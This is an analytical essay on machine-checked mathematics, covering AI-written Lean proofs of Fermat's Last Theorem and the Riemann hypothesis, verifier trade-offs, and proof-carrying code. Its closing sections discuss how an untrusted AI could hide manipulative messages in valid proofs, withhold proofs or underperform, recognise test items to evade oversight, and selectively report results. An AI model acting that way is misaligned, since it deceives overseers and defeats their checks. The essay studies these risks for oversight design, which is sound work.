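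Anthropic's account supports the second explanation. Claude reported, in an assessment of its own proof, that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of declarations elsewhere in the project, and that the files declare one basic lemma more than 300 times. Because the agents proved each statement in isolation, many of them could work at once, but they also proved the same facts repeatedly.

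The proof's length and inelegance matter little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, because Lean's kernel can check an inelegant proof and the user can keep the version of Lean that checked it. They matter more to anyone who wants to maintain the proof or build on it. Moving the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 7,620 of its 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 of them needed individual repairs. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort at Imperial College London to formalise the theorem, said the achievement shows that AI-written proofs are now robust enough to build on. The theorems within this proof do build on each other through many layers, but the repairs show that keeping them usable takes continuing work.

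Some of the length comes from writing definitions that later proofs can cite. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* puts Mathlib at over 2.2 million lines and estimates that it needs fewer than 1,000 more definitions to fully cover modern research mathematics. Axiom intends its version of the Stacks Project to be reused in the same way in algebraic geometry, where people had formalised little.

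### Human work on statements

The only mathematics Anthropic's team wrote for the Fermat proof was the one-line statement of the theorem. Comparator confirmed that the proof establishes this statement, and the project also derives Mathlib's version from it. The agents wrote thousands of intermediate statements, but a badly chosen one could not have weakened the final theorem, because the later steps would not have followed from a statement that was too weak.

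This saving applies only to readers who want the final theorem. In its assessment, Claude notes that its versions of the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and others cover only the cases the proof needs, and that nobody should cite them as formalisations of the general results. A reader who wants to use one of these versions has to check its exact statement.

The Stacks Project needs this kind of checking throughout, because people consult its definitions and individual theorems, and no single final result depends on them all. Axiom initially had one of its Lean experts teach the agents what good formal mathematics looks like. The company says the agents have since picked up this judgement on their own, which is harder to confirm than whether the code compiles.

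Checking by weaker models doesn't require formal statements, but someone has to collect questions with known answers to measure the verifier's error rate, and do so again if the questions change.

### Proving in Lean or formalising afterwards

AlphaProof and h1 start from a formal statement and search for a proof in Lean. AxiomProver first translates the problem from ordinary language into Lean and then develops the proof there, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Working directly in Lean gives the model feedback as it goes, so it won't spend hours building on a step that Lean would reject, and ensures that every finished answer has a proof. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues describe the first large-scale evaluation of this approach on open problems in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*.

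The alternative is to solve the problem in ordinary language and formalise the solution afterwards, as OpenAI did for Navier–Stokes and for its ten results of August 2026. The model can then try out ideas without writing every detail or waiting for missing definitions. If it solves 60 per cent of problems and can formalise three-quarters of its correct solutions, it will have formal proofs for 0.60 × 0.75 = 45 per cent of the problems. A person or a weaker model can still judge the correct solutions it can't formalise.

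The arrangement resembles Kim and Lee's solver and translator, except that their translator had to argue for the solver's answer even when it was wrong. A translator into Lean will fail if the answer is wrong and the formal statement is faithful, because it can't produce a valid proof of a false statement.

A failure doesn't prove the answer wrong, because the library may lack a definition or the model may have run out of time. But sometimes it reveals an error. While formalising a published proof in group theory, Axiom Math's engineers found counterexamples to a claim it relied on. The theorem still holds because other proofs exist, and the company's mathematicians developed another one, which AxiomProver formalised.

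Axiom also reduces the work by assuming published theorems, as it did for the extended Riemann hypothesis. In another of its papers, the formal proof covers only the algebraic identities at the centre of the argument, so referees have to judge the rest.

Anthropic reports that Claude formalised many of its recent results while still proving them, and that it appears to use partial Lean proofs to test its ideas. In such cases, the model finds more answers, which offsets part of the extra work of formal proof. Anthropic gives no measurement of this benefit.

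### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. A solver attempts 1,000 questions and gets 60 per cent right. A soft verifier accepts 95 per cent of the right answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. The Lean route produces accepted proofs for 45 per cent of the questions, and 98 per cent of the proved statements are faithful to the questions. The other 2 per cent count as wrong because their proofs don't answer the questions.

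| Out of 1,000 questions | Soft verifier | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 570 | 441 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 9 |
| Questions without an accepted answer | 390 | 550 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 93.4% | 98.0% |

The soft verifier gives the user 129 more right answers and 31 more wrong ones. Which route is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Let v be the value of a right answer and c the cost of relying on a wrong one, and count unanswered questions as zero:

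```
soft verifier:  570v − 40c
Lean:           441v − 9c
```

The soft verifier and Lean are equally good when 129v = 31c, or when c is about 4.2v. The soft verifier is better if c is lower than that, and Lean is better if c is between 4.2v and 49v. Above 49v, the nine unfaithful statements do more harm than the 441 right answers do good, so the user should have the statements reviewed more closely or do without the answers.

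If the computing for an attempt in Lean costs 0.05v more per question than soft checking, that adds 50v over 1,000 questions and raises the break-even point from 4.2v to about 5.8v.

These figures assume one attempt per question. Suppose the solver has no right answer to a question and submits up to ten wrong ones, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

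```
1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65
```

or 65 per cent. If this happens on all 400 questions that the solver got wrong, about 261 wrong answers get through instead of 40. Only 69 per cent of the accepted answers are then right, and Lean is better whenever a wrong answer costs more than about half of what a right one is worth.

A developer who samples ten answers and keeps the first one the verifier accepts creates the same problem, even if the solver isn't malicious. Real attempts aren't independent, so the verifier may reject all ten if they are versions of the same mistake. But a prover that learns from its rejections can get wrong answers accepted more often than chance would, as the sneaky provers did in OpenAI's experiment.

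A sound kernel rejects invalid proofs however many attempts a model makes. But if the model writes the statement as well as the proof, extra attempts can make it more likely to prove an unfaithful statement. If each new translation has a 2 per cent chance of being both unfaithful and provable, the chance of getting at least one such translation in ten attempts is about 18 per cent. Choosing the statement before the search begins and keeping it unchanged prevents this increase.

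### Choosing and combining the routes

In the example, soft checking suits a user who asks each question once and can tolerate occasional mistakes, such as a student checking homework or a programmer whose tests will catch most errors anyway. It's also the only one of the two methods available for questions that nobody can state in Lean.

Formal proof is more worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences or when a model can make many attempts, as it does in training. Lean also suits theorems with short, reviewed statements, since people can check those statements with little work. A theorem that many later results will use is a good candidate too, because it only has to be proved once.

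A developer can also use Lean first and send the remaining questions to the soft verifier. The accuracy of 93.4 per cent doesn't carry over to those questions. If the solver got all 450 questions with Lean proofs right, the other 550 include 150 right answers and 400 wrong ones. The verifier accepts about 143 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones, so only 78 per cent of the answers it accepts are right. The share is lower because the Lean proofs cover many of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, so a user needs to see which check each answer passed.

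Using the soft verifier first saves computation instead. If the developer tries to formalise only the answers the verifier accepts, the number of attempts falls from 1,000 to 610. The verifier rejects 30 right answers, and since the model can formalise three-quarters of its right answers, the number of Lean proofs falls from 450 to about 428. The developer loses about 5 per cent of the proofs but avoids 39 per cent of the attempts, most of which would have been on answers with no valid proof.

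## Certainty without understanding: the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The claim that formal proof is the limit of legibility assumes that a checker's verdict is what people want from a legible answer. In November 2026 a proof checker verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics, before any mathematician understood the proof.

### What the theorem states

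The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. This function takes a complex number s, which has a real part and an imaginary part. If the real part is above 1, the function's value is an infinite sum:

```
ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …
```

There is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and these are its trivial zeros. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

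The positions of the zeros limit how irregular the prime numbers can be. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates about 78,628 primes up to a million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis holds, the error in the estimate for primes up to x never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is a million.

Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis dates from Loeffler and Stoll's work on zeta functions:

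```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

The Lean statement covers any complex number s at which the zeta function is zero. The next condition excludes the trivial zeros, and the last excludes s = 1, where the zeta function is undefined but Lean's version still has to return a value. The conclusion is that the real part of s is 1/2.

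The proof released in November establishes this statement and four further theorems, including versions of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. That hypothesis makes the same claim about Dirichlet L-functions, which are sums like the zeta function but with a repeating pattern of coefficients. For example, 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + … carries information about how many primes leave a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. The result doesn't cover every wider family of L-functions, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out.

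### The announcement and the checks

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November. It has 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). In a four-page statement, Alpöge wrote that he had begun serious work with Claude on 6 October and turned to the distribution of primes on 20 October. On 15 November they combined several methods into the decisive step and reached the generalized hypothesis the next day.

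Alpöge chose the direction of the research. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes his remark that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and he took his description of them from a machine-written summary. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he warned in a footnote that this description "might make zero sense" and said the Lean code should settle any doubt.

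He published no proof in ordinary language. He first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but on 23 November he said the number was a joke, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. The code was real, and dozens of people compiled it within a day.

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement that "both the statement and the proof" were correct. Mint (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers on an inert export so no code in Alpöge's files could interfere. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland kept a public log of his own checks. The table combines details from HeadTopics, unwire.hk and ENTER.CO.

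| Check | Problem it could expose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | Errors in the code | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the five theorems | Gaps and extra assumptions | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compare the theorem with Mathlib's statement | A weaker or altered claim | Exact match |
| Run Nanoda on the full export | A bug in the official kernel | Accepted in about 28 minutes |
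| Run con-leche on the full export | A bug that other kernels share | Accepted in about 3 minutes |
| Run lean4lean on every file | The same | Accepted, after five files needed a higher limit on computation steps |
| Rebuild the project on an isolated machine | An export that doesn't match the source | More than 61.5 billion bytes, all identical |

On 22 November two further runs of the official kernel had still not finished, although that kernel had already accepted each file separately. Sutherland also tested the definitions by checking whether the proof would yield other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

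The kernel bugs of July and August had shown the danger of this kind of submission, a huge file that a very capable model had written and no person had read. Separately written kernels reduce that danger, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues, though they have sometimes shared bugs. A false proof would have had to get past at least four of them, all run after the summer's repairs.

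### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge's files were almost useless to a reader. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only one of them contained comments and that compiling them all took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. A volunteer project called rh-trim mapped the code and found that the final argument accounted for 6.6 per cent of it. The rest developed the theory the argument needs, much of it new to Mathlib. The volunteers tried to remove everything the main theorems didn't use. This would have cut only about 8 per cent of the code, and they never got the reduced version to compile.

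On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two new editions, with the same five main theorems. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, and the researchers gave it direction and advice.

| Edition | Lines of code | Total lines, with comments and blanks | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | About 15 million, by Sernau's count | 17.4 million | 175,187 |
| For readers | About 300,000 | 477,000 | 801 |
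| Compact | About 76,000 | 113,000 | 792 |

Sernau has revealed little about the method. He expanded the definitions until the proof was one long, flat argument, looked for simplifications, and then packed the result up again. Working on the flat version let him simplify across the boundaries between files, which had hidden much of the repetition from the volunteers. Some parts needed different mathematics. For example, new arguments let the team drop everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, a question about number fields.

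The compact edition builds in one to two hours on a 12-core machine if Mathlib is already compiled. It passed the official kernel, Comparator and several independent checkers. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished his own checks on 26 November and found no errors.

The rewrite is also evidence that the original proof is valid. If the first version had passed only because an obscure construction exploited a kernel bug, that construction would probably not have survived a rewrite to about a two-hundredth of the length. The two versions aren't fully independent, though, since Claude worked on both and the second team started from the first proof.

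### Knowing, following and understanding

A person can know that a theorem is true without being able to follow its proof. Even someone who can follow the proof may not see why the theorem is true. The difference is easier to see with a much simpler theorem, which states that the first n odd numbers add up to n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4².

Someone who hears that a kernel has accepted this theorem knows that it holds. To follow a proof by induction, a reader checks that the sum is right for n = 1, and that adding the next odd number takes it from one square to the next:

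```
n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)²
```

The algebra is easy to confirm, but a reader may still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. A picture shows the connection. When a square of n² dots is extended by one row and one column, the new dots form an L-shaped border with n along one side, n along the other and one in the corner. The total is 2n + 1, the next odd number. Someone who has seen this can ask what numbers would build up a cube in the same way.

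The November checks gave mathematicians the first kind of knowledge about the Riemann hypothesis. According to ENTER.CO, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet.

A reader could in principle follow the proof, because Lean can display the remaining goal at any point in a tactic proof, but its length was an obstacle. Someone reading one line a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 145 years for the original and 158 working days for the 76,000 lines of the compact edition.

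HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises several interviews recorded before Alpöge's announcement. In one of them, Litt said people might fail to understand a machine's proof because the machine explained it badly or because it was too complicated to read in a lifetime. The original proof was too long to read line by line in a lifetime, but the compact one isn't, so the remaining problem is mostly one of explanation.

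### The first explanations

Rubinstein has written a 15-step account of the main argument, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. One central idea is a conflict between size and divisibility. If a positive whole number is divisible by 2 ten times, it is at least 1,024. Showing that a whole number is both highly divisible and small can therefore prove that it is zero, or that some assumption about its size was wrong. The proof applies a far more elaborate version of this idea to families of functions.

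The proof produces the divisibility by linking many transformations called theta lifts into a chain. Each link adds a guaranteed amount, but the error terms grow as the chain gets longer. Alpöge singles out Claude's suggestion to use a chain of length √X for a sum over primes up to X.

An invented inequality gives an idea of why that length might work. Let R be the irregularity in the primes that the proof has to limit and m the length of the chain. Suppose the argument shows that

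```
m × R ≤ X + m²,   so   R ≤ X/m + m
```

If X is a million, chains of 10 links and 100,000 links both give a limit of 100,010 for R, while a chain of 1,000 links gives 2,000. The best choice of m is √X, which makes the limit 2√X. The real error terms are much more complicated, but people who ask where the 1/2 in the hypothesis comes from are looking for this kind of reason, and the kernel's acceptance of the proof doesn't provide one.

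Longer accounts are appearing too. The second version of Rubinstein's guide, dated 22 November, has 265 pages. He wrote it with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, and several intermediate results still lack a readable proof. A project called rh-lean-roadmap has published 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has published 1,155. AI systems did much of the work on both, and no independent reviewer has checked either in full.

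These explanations are less certain than the proof. Lean checks only the code, so the text beside it can misdescribe a correct step or give the wrong reason for it. A reader can compare a stated lemma with its Lean version, but claims about which idea matters most or why an approach works can't be checked this way. People have to judge those claims by reading them, with all the weaknesses of soft checkability.

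### When the verdict is enough

Many uses of the Riemann hypothesis require only that it be true. One is Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers. In a later form of the test, if n isn't prime, trying the whole numbers up to 2(ln n)² is enough to show it. For a 100-digit number, that means at most about 106,000 trials. Mathematicians had proved this limit only by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Once that hypothesis is a theorem, a programmer can rely on the limit without knowing anything about theta lifts.

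The same applies to much of number theory. Ken Ono, a mathematician who works with Axiom, says that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis. Any of these papers that uses a version proved in the Lean files no longer needs the assumption. For these purposes, it is enough that the checker accepts the proof and that the formal statement faithfully expresses the hypothesis.

The Lean proof provides much less to a mathematician who hopes to learn a method from it. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London distinguishes between knowing that a proof exists and understanding it, in HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. Understanding could lead to new conjectures and areas of mathematics. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile expects a proof that people understand to complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. He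 calls it "something like a Rosetta Stone" in International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

Saha's point may apply less to machines. Axiom Math announced its extension of the proof to other zeta functions nine days after Alpöge released the original, when no person had fully understood it. The extension depends on three outside theorems, but it suggests that AI systems can build on a method before people understand it.

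### A proof in ordinary language

OpenAI presented its claimed solution of a Navier–Stokes problem in a manuscript that people could read and also formulated the results fully in Lean, as Computational Complexity notes. The result, from September 2026, covers fluids under a smooth external force. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it. A few mathematicians coordinated the work but didn't contribute as subject experts, according to Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*.

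Experts could therefore start reading in September, whereas Alpöge's files gave them little to read. Yet in early December the Navier–Stokes solution had not been verified with the same certainty as the Riemann proof, according to a BBC report relayed by Știrile ProTV's *Un matematician a rezolvat o problemă veche de 160 de ani*. OpenAI also faced complaints that it had relied on other researchers' work more than it acknowledged, a dispute about credit that neither a manuscript nor a kernel can settle.

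Proofs in ordinary language can also be poorly explained. In August Alpöge announced a result about the six-dimensional sphere in a nearly 100-page paper he had written using Claude. Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, described the paper to Quanta Magazine as "so poorly written". A reader who gets stuck in such a paper has to work out whether the author skipped an easy step or made a mistake. A reader of a Lean proof may be just as lost, but can assume that the step is valid.

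Some mathematicians now check that a proof is correct before they write an explanation of it. According to Scientific American, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used Lean to confirm their proof about the Euler equations, a version of Navier–Stokes without friction, before they had an English account of it ready.

### Objections from mathematicians, and replies

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, deny that Alpöge's code is a proof in the full sense. They argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. They accept that human proofs often have gaps, tacit assumptions and small mistakes, so their standard is different from correctness. A kernel's check can't meet that standard, however reliable the kernel is.

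Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison also said in the interviews before the announcement that he wouldn't regard a 20-billion-token Lean proof that nobody could read as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for himself. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said he does mathematics to understand, and would respond to a long machine proof by asking how the machine had solved the problem. He regards rigorous proof as a test of understanding that people need because their intuition can be wrong.

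Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, replied to the same question that one could check such a proof by confirming the formal statement and running several different kernels to see whether they agree. He would consider the result a major achievement even if nobody understood it at first, and he expects researchers could then divide up the proof and study one part at a time.

De Moura and his critics disagree about whether a "proof" has to explain why a theorem is true or only establish that it is. None of them doubts that a sound kernel can establish that a theorem is true, and none claims that the kernel's check explains why. The prime-number test will work whatever mathematicians call Alpöge's files, and number theorists will still want to know why it works.

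Others object to the effect on mathematics as a profession. The Association for Human Mathematics protested against presenting such work as progress in the discipline. ENTER.CO reports that other researchers dismissed the protest as a profession defending its own interests. The dispute is not evidence that the results are wrong or that mathematicians have learned anything from them.

In a lecture in the summer of 2026, the Fields medallist Terence Tao called on mathematicians to give less reward for being first to solve a problem and more for "proof digestion", by which he means exposition, refereeing, publication and canonicalization. In the last stage, a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) sets these remarks beside Kevin Buzzard's comment on the Riemann hypothesis: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

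The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, also requires more than a proof that passes the kernel's check. Its rules normally call for publication in a recognised journal, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, although its board can accept other forms of publication. On 22 November the institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved. By early December, according to a HeadTopics digest of a Gigazine article, it had moved the problem to a list of active ones, which signals a review and not a decision. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that discussions were continuing and that the rules predate AI.

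### Whether understanding can come after certainty

The shortening is the best evidence so far that people can first establish that a proof is correct and work on understanding it afterwards. In an ordinary proof, each simplification may introduce a mistake, so a radical revision needs almost as much refereeing as the original. Sernau's team could replace whole sections and use Lean to confirm that the same theorems still followed.

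A reader can experiment in the same way, by deleting one of a lemma's hypotheses and compiling the proof again to see whether the lemma needs it. If the proof still compiles, the hypothesis was unnecessary, but if it fails, the hypothesis may be essential or the proof may merely have used it for convenience. Repeating this test over many lemmas can show which parts of an argument its conclusion depends on, without requiring the reader to trust anyone's account of it.

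However, a short proof isn't necessarily instructive. The edition for readers has about four times as many lines of code as the compact edition. ITHome reports that no mathematician had read either edition through when they appeared, and nobody has measured whether people learn more from them than from the original. The work also relied on a company's ample access to its own model. One outside developer said he was about 70 per cent of the way to a shorter proof, with 35,000 lines, using GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription. If that is right, others can do such work too, but he had not finished.

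Tao points to the precedent of the four-colour theorem, which states that any map on a plane can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Its 1976 proof relies on a computer to check a very large number of cases, and in Tao's view mathematicians still don't have a conceptually clear proof half a century later. The Riemann proof may be easier to understand, because much of it develops general theory, and Rubinstein has already extracted a line of argument from it. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind expects AI systems to become better than people at both finding and explaining proofs. If he is right, mathematicians will still need a way to tell a true explanation from one that merely satisfies them.

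## What a checked answer says about the system that produced it

Mathematicians could accept the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis without trusting Claude or Anthropic. The checkers would have given the same result if an anonymous stranger had posted the same files. Some researchers conclude that people can safely use answers from AI systems they don't trust if the answers come with proofs.

Proofs had this property long before computers checked them. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, calls a proof transferable if an expert becomes convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps. He contrasts this with a randomised version of Gary Miller's test for primes. If a number n isn't prime, at least three-quarters of the smaller numbers will show that it isn't, so the chance that ten random choices all miss is at most 1/4¹⁰, or about one in a million. Someone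 who runs the test can therefore be almost certain of the result, but a reader who sees only the ten numbers can't be, because the author may have picked ones that miss. For example, 2047 is 23 × 89, but it passes the test if the author tries only the number 2.

*Deductive proofs* (2012), a blog post about Easwaran's idea, explains the standard by comparing a proof to a debate in which the reader is an opponent with no reason to take the author's word for anything.

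### Proof-carrying code

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applies the same standard to software. An operating system sometimes has to run a program from an unknown supplier. It can check every memory access while the program runs, but this is slow. It can also require a digital signature, but this shows only who supplied the program, and a trusted supplier can sign an unsafe one.

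In proof-carrying code, the supplier attaches a proof that the program is safe:

1. The designers of the host system publish a safety policy. It contains rules for turning any program into a logical formula, axioms for proving such formulas, and a precondition that states what the host guarantees when it starts the program.
2. The supplier works out the formula for the program, proves it, and sends the program and the proof together.
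3. The host works out the formula again from the program it received, and checks that the attached proof proves it.
4. If the proof passes, the host runs the program with no further safety checks.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, the host keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. A program may read both, but it may change the data only if the tag isn't 0. The supplier sends this program:

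```
read the data
read the tag
if the tag is 0, stop
write data + 1 in place of the data
```

The host's rules turn it into the formula

```
CanRead(data) ∧ CanRead(tag) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 → CanWrite(data))
```

This follows from the precondition. If the supplier left out the third line, the formula would require `CanWrite(data)` whatever the tag was, and the precondition doesn't guarantee that.

The host derives the formula itself, so the supplier can't substitute one that is easier to prove. If someone alters the program in transit, its formula will usually change and the old proof will fail. An altered program passes only if it still obeys the policy, so it is safe to run. The proof checker was about five pages of C.

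### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that examine each packet arriving from a network and decide whether to pass it to an application. Under their policy, a filter could read only the packet and a small working area of memory, and write only to the working area. It could jump only forwards in its own code, so it always finished, and it could not modify certain processor registers.

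They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language. IP, ARP and TCP, in the table below, are standard network protocols.

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
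| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

Generating a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times as long as checking it, and the theorem prover sometimes needed a person to supply a fact about arithmetic. For a separate program with a loop, Necula and Lee also had to write a loop invariant by hand.

The proof-carrying filters ran about 10 times faster than filters in the standard Berkeley system, which interprets each filter and checks it as it runs. They also ran about 25 per cent faster than versions with safety checks inserted before memory accesses. For the TCP filter, the faster running made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets compared with the Berkeley system, and after 28,000 compared with the inserted checks. At the roughly 1,000 packets per second on the team's network, that is about 1 second and 28 seconds of traffic, respectively.

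Linux now runs supplied programs through eBPF, a descendant of the Berkeley system. Its verifier tracks the possible values of variables only roughly, so it rejects some safe programs. *bpf* (Sun, 2025) proposes letting an outside solver do the harder reasoning and return a proof for Linux to check. The paper reports that checking an 8-megabyte proof takes at most three seconds.

### The argument applied to AI

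In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) extend proof-carrying code to advanced AI. They divide the work into discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. AI systems would do most of this, but people would control the specification, with AI help, and no AI would write the proof checker. They argue that people can then validate a proof "independent of the alignment status" of the system that wrote it, meaning whether or not that system's goals match their own.

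The argument has the following steps:

1. People fix the specification, and the system that writes the answer can't change it.
2. The checker is sound, and the system had no part in building it.
3. A valid proof guarantees its conclusion, whoever wrote it.
4. An accepted answer therefore meets the specification, even if the system is unreliable or hostile.
5. The specification covers everything that people need from the system.
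6. People therefore don't need to trust the system.

If the checker is sound and the specification is fixed, an accepted answer meets the specification, which is a strong guarantee. But trust also requires the specification to cover everything people need, and a specification for an answer usually leaves out much about the system that produced it.

### Choosing among valid answers

Necula and Lee's policy limited what a filter could do to memory, but not which packets it accepted. The host would have accepted a filter that rejected every packet if the supplier had sent a valid safety proof with it.

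Many specifications allow more than one answer and leave the choice to the system that produces it. Suppose a clinic asks a model for a rota in which each of five doctors works a different weekday. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 valid rotas. If the model always gives Friday to the same doctor, every rota still passes the check. The clinic could add a condition that Fridays must rotate, but only if someone thinks of it. It could also take the choice away from the model, for example by having its own program shuffle the doctors' names.

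A proof's author also has a choice in how to write it. Christiano (2010) points out in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis could also contain a message meant to influence its readers. As one commenter put it, the proof checker ensures that the result is correct, and the user then has to remove every other freedom the author has.

Christiano proposed a filter that checks the proof and reports only whether it is valid. To recover the proof, the user asks for a proof one bit long, then two bits long, and so on until the system finds one. The user then asks for a proof of that length that begins with 0, and works out the remaining bits in the same way. The result is the shortest proof the system could find, and the first in alphabetical order among those of that length, so the system does not choose which proof the user reads. This takes about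 two questions per bit, though Christiano describes a faster version that would need only about 80 questions for a proof of length one trillion.

The procedure depends on the system supplying a proof whenever it can. Christiano hoped to ensure this with rewards and penalties, but he later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

For many theorems, a simpler remedy is to delete the proof once several kernels have accepted it, if the user only wants to know whether the theorem is true. This doesn't work for a program, because the user has to run the code that the author chose.

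### When no proof arrives

If a system returns no proof, the statement may be false or too hard for it, as with failed formalisations, or the system may have made little effort. The checker can't distinguish these cases because it has no proof to check.

The user can ask for a proof of either the statement or its negation. If the clinic adds so many conditions that a rota may be impossible, it can ask the model for either a rota or a proof that none exists. Either answer settles the question once checked, and the model can't pass off a possible rota as impossible. But if the model supplies neither, the clinic still doesn't know why it didn't.

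Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved in a given formal system. *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* describes a program that Aaronson constructed with Adam Yedidia. If ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, nobody can use it to prove that the program runs forever. But the program does run forever if a stronger theory is consistent. Lean's logic has gaps of the same kind.

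Tegmark and Omohundro go further, arguing that a safety property without a proof must have a violation that a capable attacker could find. They reason that real computers have finitely many states and that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from them. For an exactly described finite machine, this is right in principle, because one could check every state. But a one-kilobyte memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. The only proof might be too long for anyone to write down, and a user who hasn't received a proof can't conclude that none exists.

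A missing proof can still be evidence if the user knows how well the system performs. Suppose a statement is as likely to be true as false, and the system proves 90 per cent of true statements of this kind. If it returns nothing, the probability that the statement is true falls to

```
0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09
```

or about 9 per cent. If the system would have returned nothing in either case, the probability stays at 50 per cent. An accepted proof is equally strong evidence whoever wrote it, but the weight of a missing one depends entirely on the author.

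Developers can estimate the 90 per cent by mixing in statements for which they already have proofs. This would expose a general lack of effort, but not a system that had learned to evade oversight and could recognise the test statements. Developers can also give a statement that one model failed to prove to a different model. If the second model proves it, the first did not fail because the statement was false.

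### Choosing which results to deliver

A collection of proofs can mislead even when each one proves its own theorem. Suppose a company is choosing between two encryption programs based on 20 desirable properties. A model returns 12 proofs for the first program and 3 for the second. The second may still have all 20 properties, and the model may have spent less time on it or left out proofs it had found. The hand-picked numbers in the primality test raise the same problem, but there the selection is among the steps of one argument rather than among whole results.

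The company can reduce the problem by fixing the list in advance and requiring a proof, a disproof or an admission of failure for every property and program. This makes gaps visible, and would have shown that some SP1 instructions had no theorem.

A specification can also require completeness. If someone asks for a whole number whose square is 16, a model can answer 4 and prove it. If the person needs every such number, the statement should be

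```lean
∀ x : ℤ, x ^ 2 = 16 ↔ x = 4 ∨ x = -4
```

A model can't prove a version of this that leaves out −4. The remedy works when people can describe the full set of results they want, but not when they ask a model to report anything interesting about a subject, because then the model also decides what to look at.

Selection can also happen before the proof begins. Koomullil (2026), in *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, describes a system in which machine-learning models extract evidence from documents and score how well a product matches a patent claim. Lean then checks calculations based on the scores. Koomullil notes that the guarantee holds only if the scores are right. The certificate will still pass if a model overlooks the most important passage.

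### What happened while the system worked

A theorem about prime numbers contains no information about the computer that found its proof. The proof is equally valid whether or not the system used far more computing time than its owner expected, sent confidential files to an outside service, or deleted data.

A commenter in *How much friendliness is enough* distinguishes output from process by asking for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and adding a condition on what the system does "along the way". A kernel can check the proof, but not whether the system met that condition.

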